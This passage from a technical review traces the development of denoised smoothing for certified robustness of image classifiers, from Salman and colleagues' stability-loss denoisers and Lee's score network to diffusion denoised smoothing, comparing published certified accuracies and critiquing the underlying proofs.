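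The resulting pictures can look worse. At σ = 1.0, a fine-tuned denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than the squared-error denoiser but left strange artefacts in a picture of an elephant that the latter had rendered more cleanly. The stability loss has no term for resemblance to the original, so the denoiser can produce any image that the classifier labels correctly. Its output is no longer an estimate of the posterior mean, so Tweedie's formula cannot convert it into a score.

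A denoiser trained on the stability loss also depends on the classifier that supplied the gradients. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a denoiser trained only on this loss needed 14 surrogate classifiers to transfer well to an unseen ResNet-110, especially at high noise. A denoiser trained first on squared error and then on the stability loss needed only one. Even with 14 surrogates, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 20%, compared with 41% with full access to the classifier. At σ = 0.50 with query access, denoisers trained only on squared error had higher certified accuracy at small radii than those trained on the stability loss.

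Training a denoiser with the stability loss is also slow. The table gives average training times in hours for one denoiser at one noise level, on one Nvidia P100 card for CIFAR-10 and four V100 cards for ImageNet. The ImageNet fine-tuning time is for a ResNet-50.

| Denoiser | Squared error | Squared error, then stability | Stability from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 1.10 | 9.80 |
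| wide DnCNN, CIFAR-10 | 3.05 | 3.80 | 26.00 |
| MemNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.13 | 2.79 | 20.83 |
| DnCNN, ImageNet | 8.78 | 51.11 | not tried |

Most of the extra time comes from more passes over the training images. CIFAR-10 training took 600 passes instead of 90 for the last column, and ImageNet training took 20 more after the first 5. Sending gradients through the ResNet-50 made each ImageNet pass only about a fifth longer.

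The fine-tuned ImageNet denoiser takes 51 hours, or about two days, to train, not much less than the three days Cohen and colleagues needed to train a whole classifier on slightly slower cards. Training nine of these denoisers, one for each combination of three noise types and three noise levels, would take 19 days. Nine squared-error denoisers would take a little over three days, and the defender could put them in front of any classifier.

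A second reviewer asked whether a denoiser trained on Gaussian noise could remove Laplace noise, and considered separate training for each noise type a practical limitation. Salman and colleagues accepted that other noise types would need their own denoisers. Levine and Feizi later used Salman and colleagues' code to train 18 denoisers on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three noise types (uniform noise and both versions of splitting noise), three noise levels and two losses. At high noise, uniform noise still gave lower certified accuracy than splitting noise, and Levine and Feizi suggested that uniform noise may be harder for a denoiser to learn.

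### A denoiser from a learned density

Saeed Saremi, who had written *Neural Empirical Bayes* with Hyvärinen, reached denoised smoothing from the other direction. Saremi and Srivastava (2020), in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities*, began with the distribution of noisy images and derived the denoiser from it. Their network outputs a single number for each noisy image, the energy φ(y), which approximates −log p_σ(y) up to a constant. The gradient of the energy is the score with its sign reversed, so Tweedie's formula becomes

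x̂(y) = y − σ²∇φ(y).

Training the energy network minimizes the squared error between x̂(y) and the clean image, which is denoising score matching again. This requires neither labels nor a classifier. An ordinary classifier then labels x̂(y) for each noisy copy, and the vote proceeds as usual. Saremi and Srivastava call the result an empirical Bayes smoothed classifier.

They could calculate the effect exactly in one simple case, the classifier h(x) = sign(w·x + b), which separates two labels with a flat boundary. Without a denoiser, smoothing leaves this classifier's predictions unchanged, because most of a Gaussian cloud lies on the same side of a flat boundary as its centre. Cohen and colleagues had proved that the certified radius in this case is the distance from the input to the boundary.

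Now suppose that the clean data are themselves Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ₀ in every direction. The posterior mean is then βy, where β = 1/(1 + σ²/σ₀²), so the denoiser shrinks every noisy copy towards zero. Saremi and Srivastava proved that the smoothed classifier becomes h(βx), with certified radius

|w·βx + b| / (β‖w‖).

They present this as an improvement on the original distance because dividing by β enlarges the radius, but the numerator changes too. In one dimension, take σ = σ₀ = 1, so that β = ½, and let the classifier label x "plus" when x + 1 is positive. Its boundary is at −1, and the denoiser moves it to −2. The radius at 1 grows from 2 to 3, the radius at −3 shrinks from 2 to 1, and a point at −1.5 changes its label. Replacing b with b/β and using no denoiser would give the same result, and if b is zero, nothing changes. The theorem shows that denoising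 can enlarge a radius, but it is weak evidence that denoising makes a classifier better.

The experiments are more convincing. Real images form clusters, and when data form two clusters, the posterior mean has a second term that pulls each noisy copy towards the nearer cluster. This effectively bends the flat boundary, and Saremi and Srivastava could no longer calculate the radius. They tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a linear classifier that correctly classified 92.18% of clean test images. The table gives the higher of the certified accuracies at σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.6, in per cent.

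| Classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear, no denoiser | 71 | 30 | 7 | 1 |
| linear, with denoiser | 88 | 77 | 56 | 28 |
| adversarially trained behind the denoiser | 98 | 95 | 81 | 57 |

At σ = 0.6, the denoiser gave a smaller radius than plain smoothing for only 26 of the 10,000 test digits. The last row comes from a classifier that Saremi and Srivastava trained on denoised images with adversarial examples, so it lacks the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged. It also uses a million noisy copies per digit, ten times as many as the linear rows. Up to radius 1.5, its certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy under attack of the best empirical defence they compared it with.

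This was the first use of a learned smoothed density for certified classification, and it had the main parts of later score-based denoising: a network trained without labels, Tweedie's formula and an interchangeable classifier. However, each energy function worked for only one σ, so a defender needed a new network for every noise level. MNIST is also a much easier test than CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, because its digits are grey images of 784 pixels with little detail to lose.

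Saremi and Srivastava also proposed following the first denoising step with many small random steps, guided by the energy at a much lower noise level (σ = 0.05 in their example), and then denoising once more. The final digits looked cleaner, but one noisy copy already resembled a 9 so closely that a person would have misread it. They did not use this procedure for certification. Their example used 100 steps per copy, so a certificate based on 100,000 copies would take 10 million gradient evaluations for a single digit.

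## One score network in place of many denoisers, 2021

At the start of 2021, a defender who wanted denoised smoothing at four noise levels had to train four denoisers. Kyungmin Lee, of South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, proposed replacing them with a single score network like those Song and Ermon had built to generate images. Lee presented the idea at an ICLR workshop on security and safety in machine learning. The paper's one-step denoiser runs the network once per noisy copy and works only for Gaussian noise, while its multi-step denoiser runs the network 32 times per copy and can also handle other noise types.

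### Denoising in one step

The one-step denoiser is Tweedie's formula with the network's output s in place of the true score:

x̂(y) = y + σ² s(y; σ).

The defender can change the noise level σ and keep the same network. Training involves no classifier, so the network can also go in front of any classifier.

Lee used NCSNv2, a network design that Song and Ermon introduced in *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020). Their 2019 network had some separate parameters for each noise level. They had since noticed that the length of a trained network's score was proportional to 1/σ, so NCSNv2 computes a single output u(y) from the image alone and divides it by σ. The one-step denoiser then simplifies to y + σu(y), and the network has to infer the noise level from the image.

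### Climbing towards the most probable image

The multi-step denoiser looks for the clean image that is most probable given the noisy one, known as the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a clean image x given y is proportional to p(x) q(y − x), where q is the density of the noise. Maximising this is the same as minimising

−log p(x) − log q(y − x).

The first term is large for images that are improbable in themselves, and the second is large for images that could have produced y only through improbable noise. For Gaussian noise, the second term is ‖y − x‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Gradient descent starts at x = y and repeats the update

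x ← x + α [ s(x; σ̃) + (y − x)/σ² ],

where α is the step size. The gradient of log p is unknown, so the score at a noise level σ̃ stands in for it. The score pulls x towards more probable images, and the other part pulls it back towards y. (In Lee's paper, the symbol φ means log q in one equation and −log q in another, so anyone implementing the method has to correct the sign.) For a different noise type, only the part with y changes, and Lee also tested the method on Laplace and uniform noise.

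Others had used generative adversarial networks or invertible networks to approximate p(x). Lee rejected adversarial networks because they tend to miss some kinds of image, and invertible networks because they need too many steps for a method that has to denoise thousands of copies.

The MAP estimate and the posterior mean can differ a lot. In the earlier example with clean values −1 and +1, σ = 0.5 and y = 0.3, the posterior mean is 0.834, while the MAP estimate is 1. *Denoising* (2024) gives an example in which −log p(x) is proportional to |x|, so values near zero are the most common. The MAP denoiser then sets every small noisy value to exactly zero and moves larger ones towards zero by a fixed amount, whereas the posterior mean does not set a whole range of values to zero.

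A classifier trained on sharp photographs may not do better with the MAP estimate than with a blurred average, because the most probable image may not look like a photograph. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that steers a diffusion model towards the most probable clean images for a given noisy one. At high noise levels it produced blank images, at moderate levels cartoon-like drawings, and at low levels blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. Plain images can each have a very high density and still be rare, because there are vastly more detailed images. A denoiser that found the exact MAP estimate could therefore remove detail that a classifier needs.

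### Thirty-two levels, one step each

A small σ̃ gives a loss close to the true one, but the network's score at that level is unreliable for a very noisy image. A large σ̃ gives a reliable score, but for the wrong distribution. Lee therefore lowers σ̃ during the descent, a technique called simulated annealing. The levels σᵢ run from 1.0 down to 0.01, each about 14% below the one before, and the algorithm takes one step at each.

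In the two-value example, the smoothed loss has its minimum at 0.30 when σ̃ = 1, at 0.64 when σ̃ = 0.5, at 0.97 when σ̃ = 0.1 and at 0.9997 when σ̃ = 0.01. By σ̃ = 0.1, a second minimum has appeared near −0.95, on the wrong side. A descent that started at a high σ̃ and followed the first minimum as σ̃ decreased would already be far from the second.

The step size at each level is α σᵢ²/σ̃², with α = 0.00002 for Gaussian noise. Lee doesn't define σ̃ in this rule, but in the sampler from Song and Ermon that it adapts, the corresponding quantity is the smallest level, which here is 0.01. The step size is then 0.2σᵢ². Write D(x; σᵢ) for the one-step denoiser at level σᵢ. Since σᵢ² s(x; σᵢ) equals D(x; σᵢ) − x, the update becomes

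x ← x + 0.2 [D(x; σᵢ) − x] + 0.2 (σᵢ²/σ²)(y − x).

Each step moves the image a fifth of the way towards its one-step estimate, then corrects it towards y by an amount that shrinks as σᵢ falls. Unlike Song and Ermon's image generator, the algorithm adds no new noise. It needs 32 network evaluations per copy, or 320,000 to certify an image with 10,000 copies.

### The recovery theorem

Lee also proved a bound on how far the multi-step estimate can be from the clean image. Suppose that the clean image x* is a peak of p, that the noise is Gaussian, and that −log p is μ-strongly convex in a neighbourhood of x*, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. According to the theorem, gradient descent at a fixed σ̃ then reaches a point whose expected distance from x* is at most

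σ√d (1 + μσ̃²)/(1 + μσ̃² + μσ²) + σ̃√d.

In the first term, σ√d is the typical length of the noise, and the fraction is the share that remains after denoising. A sharper peak (a larger μ) leaves less noise. The second term is needed because smoothing p with extra noise of level σ̃ can shift the peak.

With σ = 0.5, σ̃ = 0.01 and an illustrative value of μ = 100, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 27.7. The first term is 1.1 and the second is 0.55, so the total is about 1.6. A cropped ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixel values, and the same settings give a total of 11.4, seven times as much. The error per pixel value is about 0.03 in both cases, so the growth with √d isn't a weakness in itself.

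The bound rises with σ only until σ² reaches 1/μ + σ̃², which is σ = 0.1 in this example. It then falls, from 2.5 at σ = 0.25 to 1.1 at σ = 1, contrary to Lee's remark that it rises with σ and that more noise therefore makes recovery harder. The fall comes from the assumption that the clean image is a peak of p. As the noise increases, the estimate depends more on p, whose peak is assumed to be the right answer. The results from Karczewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary photographs are not peaks.

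The assumption about the neighbourhood is even harder to satisfy. Descent starts at y, so the convex neighbourhood has to include y. Song and Ermon show that the length of the noise hardly varies in high dimensions. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the length is 27.7 with a standard deviation of only 0.35, so the neighbourhood needs a radius of about 28. They also report that the median distance between two CIFAR-10 training images is around 18. A ball of radius 28 around a typical image therefore contains more than half of the others, yet strong convexity allows only one peak in the ball.

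With μ = 100, an image 18 away from x* would have to be at least e^16,200 times less probable than x*. Lowering μ to 1 reduces the factor to e^162, which is still implausibly large, and raises the bound to 22.7, more than the typical distance between two unrelated images. The proof requires an even stronger assumption, because it uses a lemma about smoothed densities that assumes this shape everywhere, not just near x*.

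The proof of the second term also has a gap. Lee bounds the shift of the peak by the 2-Wasserstein distance between p and its smoothed version, which is the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. That distance is at most σ̃√d here. But it is an average over the whole distribution, and a peak can move further.

Take a single pixel value whose density is zero below 0, highest at 0 and proportional to e^(−x) above it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves the peak from 0 to about 0.027, nearly three times the Wasserstein bound. Multiplying the density by a very wide Gaussian would make it strongly log-concave, as the proof requires, and barely change these numbers. With d such values, both distances grow by √d, so the violation remains. (The proof also measures the noise from x* at a point where it should measure from the smoothed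 peak. Correcting this would only add a fraction of the same shift.)

Pesme, Meanti and colleagues (2025), in *MAP Estimation with Denoisers*, prove a sounder result for a similar algorithm. At step k, counting from zero, it replaces x with a weighted average of the denoised x and the original y. The weight on y is 1/(k + 2), and the denoiser's noise variance is τ/(k + 1), where setting τ = σ² gives the MAP problem above. After k steps, the distance from the MAP estimate is at most

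(ln k + 7)/(k + 1) × (initial distance + τ²M√d).

Here M is the largest value of the third derivative of log p. M limits how far smoothing can move the minimum, which the Wasserstein distance cannot do. The theorem does not cover the one-pixel example, which has no finite M because of its sharp edge at 0.

The guarantee also requires p to be log-concave, which rules out separate clusters of images. Pesme and colleagues call this assumption "clearly idealised". Even when it holds, the factor after 32 steps is about 0.32. Neither theorem is therefore very informative about real photographs, and the case for multi-step denoising depends on experiments. The robustness certificates are unaffected, because they hold for any denoiser.

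### Training and results

Lee trained the network with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.00001 for 300,000 updates, and used the deepest version of NCSNv2 for ImageNet. For image generation, Song and Ermon recommended a top noise level as large as the greatest distance between two training images, which is 50 for CIFAR-10. Lee could use a top level of 1.0 because a denoiser starts from a noisy copy of one image and doesn't have to move from one image to another.

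Lee trained on different sequences of noise levels for one-step and multi-step denoising. The one-step sequence had 20 evenly spaced levels from 0.05 to 1.0, including the common smoothing levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The multi-step sequence had the 32 levels of the annealing algorithm, which include only 1.0 of those three. Lee writes that all the experiments used one score network per dataset, which is hard to reconcile with two training sequences. Lee adds in the appendix that combining the sequences "doesn't change the overall results", but gives no figures for a combined network.

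Lee's setup is otherwise close to that of Salman and colleagues. Both used the same pretrained classifiers and 10,000 noisy copies per image. The table gives certified accuracy (%) at six ℓ2 radii. Lee's rows are for one-step denoising, and the "trained on noise" rows are again Salman and colleagues' figures for the method of Cohen and colleagues.

| Dataset | Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
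|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Salman and colleagues, query access | 48 | 31 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| ImageNet | Salman and colleagues, full access | 50 | 33 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| ImageNet | Lee, one score network | 56 | 41 | 30 | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| ImageNet | classifier trained on noise | 62 | 52 | 45 | 39 | 34 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 | Salman and colleagues, query access | 45 | 20 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
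| CIFAR-10 | Salman and colleagues, full access | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 | 16 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee, one score network | 60 | 42 | 28 | 19 | 11 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | classifier trained on noise | 59 | 45 | 31 | 21 | 18 | 13 |

On ImageNet, the score network did 5 to 10 percentage points better than the separately trained denoisers at every radius, even though it had no access to the classifier. It did worse than a classifier trained on noise, by 6 points at radius 0.25 and 18 points at radius 1.5.

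The CIFAR-10 results are more mixed. Lee's claim that they are better than the original denoised smoothing and on par with training on noise holds only at small radii. The score network beat the full-access denoisers at radii of 0.25 and 0.5, matched them at 0.75 and 1.0, and trailed them by 5 and 7 points at the two largest radii. The query-access denoisers are arguably the fairer comparison because they too were trained without the target classifier. The score network certified more than twice as many images as they did at 0.5, but fewer at 1.5.

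Smoothing with σ = 0.25 cannot certify radii of 1.25 or 1.5, so results at those radii require σ = 0.5 or more, where the posterior mean is blurrier. That may favour Salman and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 denoisers, which were trained on the stability loss from the start. Their ImageNet denoisers were small and only briefly fine-tuned with that loss, which probably explains why Lee's method compares better on ImageNet.

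Lee changed the network design and the training loss together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A larger denoiser trained on squared error at a single noise level might have closed some of the gap. Lee did train the same design on one level at a time and found that training on many levels worked better. But Lee reports no training times, so the paper doesn't establish that one large score network takes less compute to train than several small denoisers.

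Lee provides accuracy curves for the multi-step denoiser but no table. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues later found in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) that classifiers were more accurate after one denoising step than after many. Their many-step procedure adds fresh noise at each step, which can destroy information about the original image, so the finding doesn't directly apply to Lee's descent, which adds no noise.

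Lee also put the same CIFAR-10 score network in front of four classifiers: a ResNet-18, a ResNet-110 and two wide ResNets. Those with higher accuracy on clean images also had higher certified accuracy. Lee attributes this to the denoiser not being fitted to any particular classifier, which may be right, but the experiment included no fitted denoiser for comparison. In Salman and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, fitted denoisers also gave higher certified accuracy with better classifiers. At radius 0.5, it was 29% with a ResNet-18, 32% with a ResNet-34 and 33% with a ResNet-50. Lee's result does imply that a defender can upgrade the classifier without retraining the denoiser.

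Carlini and colleagues credit Lee with being the first to study this combination, but write that it brought no significant gains in accuracy, probably because the generative models of the time were not good enough. That is fair to the CIFAR-10 results but a little harsh on the ImageNet ones. Lee also saw the network as the weak point. In the paper's conclusion, Lee mentions the difficulty of estimating the score of high-dimensional data and suggests that "using better architecture or devising faster optimization algorithm might help", without specifying whether the faster algorithm is for training the network or for denoising each copy.

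## Ready-made diffusion models as the score network, 2022

Better score networks were available by 2022 because researchers working on image generation had trained and published much larger diffusion models. Carlini and colleagues put each of two such models in front of a published classifier, and trained nothing for their main results. They call the method diffusion denoised smoothing and write that it requires "no new technical ideas". It only needed a conversion between two ways of adding noise.

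### Converting the noise

Randomized smoothing leaves the image at full strength and adds noise to it, so that y = x + σz, where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The published diffusion models expect a noisy image in which the original has been dimmed:

x_t = √α_t x + √(1 − α_t) z.

Here t is the timestep, a position on a fixed schedule that runs from the clean image to nearly pure noise. Along the schedule, α_t falls from 1 towards 0.

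Multiplying the smoothing copy y by √α_t gives √α_t x + √α_t σz. The image part now has the right weight. The noise part does too if √α_t σ = √(1 − α_t), and squaring both sides gives

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, or α_t = 1/(1 + σ²).

For σ = 0.5, α_t is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The defender multiplies the noisy image by √0.8, about 0.894, which reduces the noise from 0.5 to 0.447, the square root of 0.2. Because α_t decreases with t, a simple search finds the timestep at which it equals 0.8. Some schedules also have a formula for the timestep. In one that Nichol and Dhariwal recommend, α_t is cos²(πt/2T) apart from a small offset, where T is the number of timesteps. The condition becomes σ = tan(πt/2T), so σ = 0.5 corresponds to a t of about 0.3T.

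The network outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise z, and the estimated clean image is

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) ε̂)/√α_t = y − σε̂.

This is Tweedie's formula with −ε̂/σ as the score, so the one-step denoiser is Lee's with a different network. The diffusion model receives t as an input, whereas Lee's network had to estimate the noise level from the image.

### The algorithm and the pixel range

The defender looks up t once for the chosen σ. For each copy, they add noise to the image, multiply by √α_t, run the diffusion model once, and give the result to the classifier. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues then uses the label counts. A defender who wants a label but no radius can use fewer copies. The algorithm then applies a binomial test to the two most frequent labels and abstains if the difference between their counts could easily be due to chance.

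These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, while results in this field use values from 0 to 1. Distances are twice as large on the model's scale, so Carlini and colleagues halve the certified radius. For example, if σ is 0.5 on the model's scale and the lower bound on the vote share is 0.99, the radius is 1.16 on that scale and 0.58 on the usual one.

Noise levels double as well. The levels in their results (0.25, 0.5 and 1.0) must refer to the 0-to-1 scale, because they report 71.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Otherwise, σ = 0.25 with 10,000 copies could not certify a radius above about 0.40. The networks therefore received noise of 0.5, 1 and 2 on their own scale, with α_t equal to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Forgetting to halve the radius produces false certificates, while picking the wrong timestep only lowers accuracy.

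### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet denoiser is Dhariwal and Nichol's 2021 diffusion model, which has 552 million parameters. Carlini and colleagues used the version that takes no class label as input, since the defender doesn't know the class. The classifier, BEiT-large, has 305 million parameters and labels 88.6% of clean images correctly.

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at five ℓ2 radii. The "best earlier result" row gives the highest figure at each radius among the earlier methods that Carlini and colleagues list. The last row is from *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which reran the method with the same diffusion model and classifier.

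| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 41 | 24 | 11 | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues, classifier trained on noise | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| best earlier result | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| rerun by Xiao and colleagues | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |

At radius 0.5, the gain is 30 percentage points over Lee and 14 over the best earlier method of any kind, with two downloaded networks that were not designed for certification.

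The claims about larger radii are less certain. Carlini and colleagues write that their method outperforms earlier ones up to radius 2 and falls 7 points behind at radius 3. In their table, however, DRT, a 2021 method for training ensembles of smoothed classifiers, is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2 and 10 points ahead at 3. With 1,000 test images, a gap of one or two points could be chance. In the rerun, on 500 images, the diffusion model is well ahead at 1.5 and about level at 2. Its lead therefore ends somewhere between radius 1 and radius 2, but the published figures don't show exactly where.

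### How much of the gain came from the score network

The ImageNet comparison changes both the score network and the classifier, so it can't confirm the view of Carlini and colleagues that Lee's score network was the weak point. Lee used a ResNet-50, while Carlini and colleagues used BEiT, which is larger, more accurate and pretrained on more images.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments separate some of these factors. All four use the same 50-million-parameter diffusion model. One classifier, a Wide-ResNet-28-10, was trained only on CIFAR-10. The other, a ViT-B/16 transformer, was trained first on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, and then on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning here means training the classifier further on CIFAR-10 images that have been noised and then denoised. The figures are certified accuracy in per cent.

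| Classifier behind the denoiser | Extra data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 (Lee's score network) | no | 60 | 42 | 28 | 19 |
| Wide-ResNet | no | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| ViT | yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | no | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

At radius 0.5, replacing the Wide-ResNet with the ViT adds 7 points. This gain can't be attributed to extra data alone, because the ViT also has more than twice as many parameters and a different design. Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet adds 8 points without any extra data, which puts it level with or ahead of the unmodified ViT at every radius. This fits Carlini and colleagues' explanation that the ViT is better at handling the slightly unnatural images a denoiser produces. A weaker classifier can learn to handle these images by training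 on them.

Because the score network never changes, the experiment measures only the classifier's contribution. The 14-point gap between Lee's result and the plain Wide-ResNet at radius 0.5 still combines the effects of a new score network and a new classifier. Lee also tested a Wide-ResNet-28-10 but published only curves for it. Using 100,000 noisy copies instead of 10,000 makes little difference at this radius.

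Later results allow a rough estimate of how many of the 14 points came from the classifier. In *Consistency Purification*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) put a ResNet-56 (a shorter relative of Lee's ResNet-110) and a Wide-ResNet-28-10 behind the same denoiser. At radius 0.5, the Wide-ResNet was only 2 points better. With another denoiser the difference was 7 points, but that denoiser had been fine-tuned with guidance from a Wide-ResNet. If the classifier accounts for 2 to 7 of the 14 points, the score network accounts for at least half.

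Li and colleagues also varied the diffusion model alone. With a fixed ViT and one-step denoising, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.6% with the model that Carlini and colleagues had used and 58.8% with EDM, a 2022 diffusion model from Karras and colleagues. EDM was better at all four radii. This is fairly good evidence that a better score network helps, although the test used only 500 images. (It also shows how much such figures vary: Carlini and colleagues had reported 63.0% for the first combination.)

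On ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues tried the published diffusion model with a Wide-ResNet-50-2 trained only on the standard 1,000-class dataset. Certified accuracy was 67% at radius 0.25 and 48% at radius 0.75, compared with Lee's 56% and 30%. BEiT reached 76% at radius 0.25 in the same experiment. The switch from Wide-ResNet to BEiT therefore accounts for about 9 of the 20 points between Lee and BEiT at that radius. The other 11 come from the score network and the switch between two kinds of ResNet, in unknown proportions. Carlini and colleagues did not report a test of Lee's score network with the newer classifiers, which would have measured the score network's contribution directly. They did find that, with the classifier fixed, denoisers trained on wider ranges of noise generally did better than those trained on narrower ranges.

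### One step or the full reverse process

A diffusion model generates an image by repeating a denoising step hundreds of times. At each timestep, the network estimates the clean image, and the sampler mixes this estimate with the current noisy image and some fresh noise to produce a slightly less noisy image. This gives sharper pictures than a single step, so it would seem natural to use the same procedure to denoise images for randomized smoothing.

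Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did worse on the sharper images produced by the full diffusion process than on those from a single denoising step. In their examples at σ = 1.0, one step gives a blurry but mostly faithful version of the original, while the full process gives a convincing photograph with invented details, sometimes of a different object. They argue that the network has all the available information about the original at the first step, and that adding fresh noise at later steps can only destroy some of it.

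The evidence in that part of their paper is only example pictures. Xiao and colleagues measured certified accuracy on ImageNet and found that it fell as they increased the number of random denoising steps, when each noisy copy went through the process once. They also prove that an exact version of the process would draw one clean image at random from all those that could have produced the noisy one, according to their probabilities.

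The earlier example with clean values −1 and +1 shows why a random draw is worse for classification. If σ = 1 and the classifier uses the sign of the denoised value, the posterior mean gives the right class 84% of the time, just as the noisy value would, because the two always have the same sign. A random draw is right only about 78% of the time, because it sometimes gives the less probable value. At y = 0.3, for instance, it gives −1 in 35% of cases.

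A vote over many random draws removes this penalty. Xiao and colleagues run the reverse process 40 times on every noisy copy, with 10 steps each time, and use the most common label. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.0 from 59.8% to 67.0%. The vote takes 400 network evaluations per noisy copy instead of one.

### A sampler without fresh noise

Randomness is not essential to multi-step denoising. A deterministic sampler follows a differential equation that carries noisy images back to clean ones. In the form that Li and colleagues use, it is

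dx/dσ = −σ ∇log p_σ(x) = (x − D(x; σ))/σ,

where D(x; σ) is the one-step estimate and the second equality is Tweedie's formula. Lowering the noise level from σ to σ′ in one simple step gives

x ← (σ′/σ) x + (1 − σ′/σ) D(x; σ).

Each step moves the image part of the way towards its current one-step estimate and adds no random noise. Lee's multi-step denoiser was similar but also pulled the image back towards the noisy original.

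Carlini and colleagues tested the deterministic sampler from Karras and colleagues on CIFAR-10. It takes 18 steps and 35 network evaluations, since every step but the last uses a second evaluation to correct the first. The table gives the percentage of denoised images that each classifier labelled correctly, which is not the same as certified accuracy.

| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
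|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | one step | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
| Wide-ResNet | deterministic sampler | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| ViT | one step | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| ViT | deterministic sampler | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

The sampler beat one step in every case, so the problem with the full reverse process was mainly its randomness. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes the problem to network errors that accumulate over many steps. That may contribute, but the error accumulated over 35 evaluations was evidently too small to cancel the sampler's benefit.

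The two-value example suggests where the benefit comes from. For σ = 1 and y = 0.3, the posterior mean is 0.291, which is unlike either clean value. Li and colleagues show that the differential equation takes every positive y to +1 and every negative y to −1. The result contains no more information about the original than the posterior mean does, and a classifier that uses only the sign would give the same labels either way. But a classifier trained only on −1 and +1 might handle 0.291 badly. The table is consistent with this. At σ = 1.0, the Wide-ResNet, which is bad at blurry images, gains 18 points from the sampler, while the ViT gains 3.

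The sampler can still produce a realistic image that is the wrong one. Suppose that 90% of clean values are +1 and 10% are −1, again with σ = 1. The sampler has to reproduce those proportions, and its paths cannot cross in one dimension, so it sends the lowest 10% of noisy values to −1. These include −0.9, even though the original is more likely to be +1, with a probability of about 60%. Li and colleagues make the general point that the equation guarantees the right distribution of outputs, but not that each output keeps the meaning of its input.

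The certified gains are also smaller than the Wide-ResNet figures suggest. Using the same EDM network and a ViT, Li and colleagues found that replacing one-step denoising with the deterministic sampler raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 58.8% to 60.4%. The sampler would also be slow on large images. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that one-step denoising of 10,000 copies of a single ImageNet picture took 553 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for classifying them with a ResNet-50. At 35 evaluations per copy, the denoising would take more than five hours.

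### Why the lead disappears at large radii

Large radii require a large σ, and the diffusion model's advantage shrinks as σ grows. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, Carlini and colleagues classify 60.0% of images correctly, but only 13.1% with a radius of at least 3. DRT classifies fewer images correctly, 49.8%, but 23.4% with a radius of at least 3.

Part of the difference may come from sampling. A radius of 3 at σ = 1.0 requires a vote share of at least 99.87%. With 10,000 copies, at most 3 can get a different label, while with 100,000, as Cohen and colleagues used, about 100 can. The same limit applies at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.5. But Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 copies on CIFAR-10 and still did worse than the best earlier methods at radius 1.0, with 32.1% against 39.8%.

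They hypothesize that diffusion models "hallucinate" when the noise is extreme, so that the denoised image shows features of another class. This explanation fits the full reverse process better than the one-step denoiser used for the certified results, because they describe the one-step images as blurry but mostly faithful. Hallucination may still play some part, since *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also reports it in denoised smoothing.

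Zhang and colleagues blame the classifier, because a standard classifier is less robust than one trained for smoothing. Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuning results support this. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised the smoothed Wide-ResNet's accuracy at radius 0 from 33.2% to 55.1%, and its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 13.6% to 29.9%. The denoiser was the same before and after, so the images must have contained useful information that the original classifier could not use. With the best noise level for each, fine-tuning reduced the Wide-ResNet's shortfall against the best earlier method at radius 1.0 from about 14 points to 3. Fine-tuning does require the defender to train the classifier again, but this takes little time compared with training a diffusion model.

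## How one network covers every noise level, 2019 to 2026

The diffusion models that Carlini and colleagues downloaded could denoise at all three of their noise levels, whereas Salman and colleagues had trained a new denoiser for each. In experiments, a shared network did better than specialists of the same size, even though it had to learn many functions, one for the posterior mean at each σ.

### How the network receives the noise level

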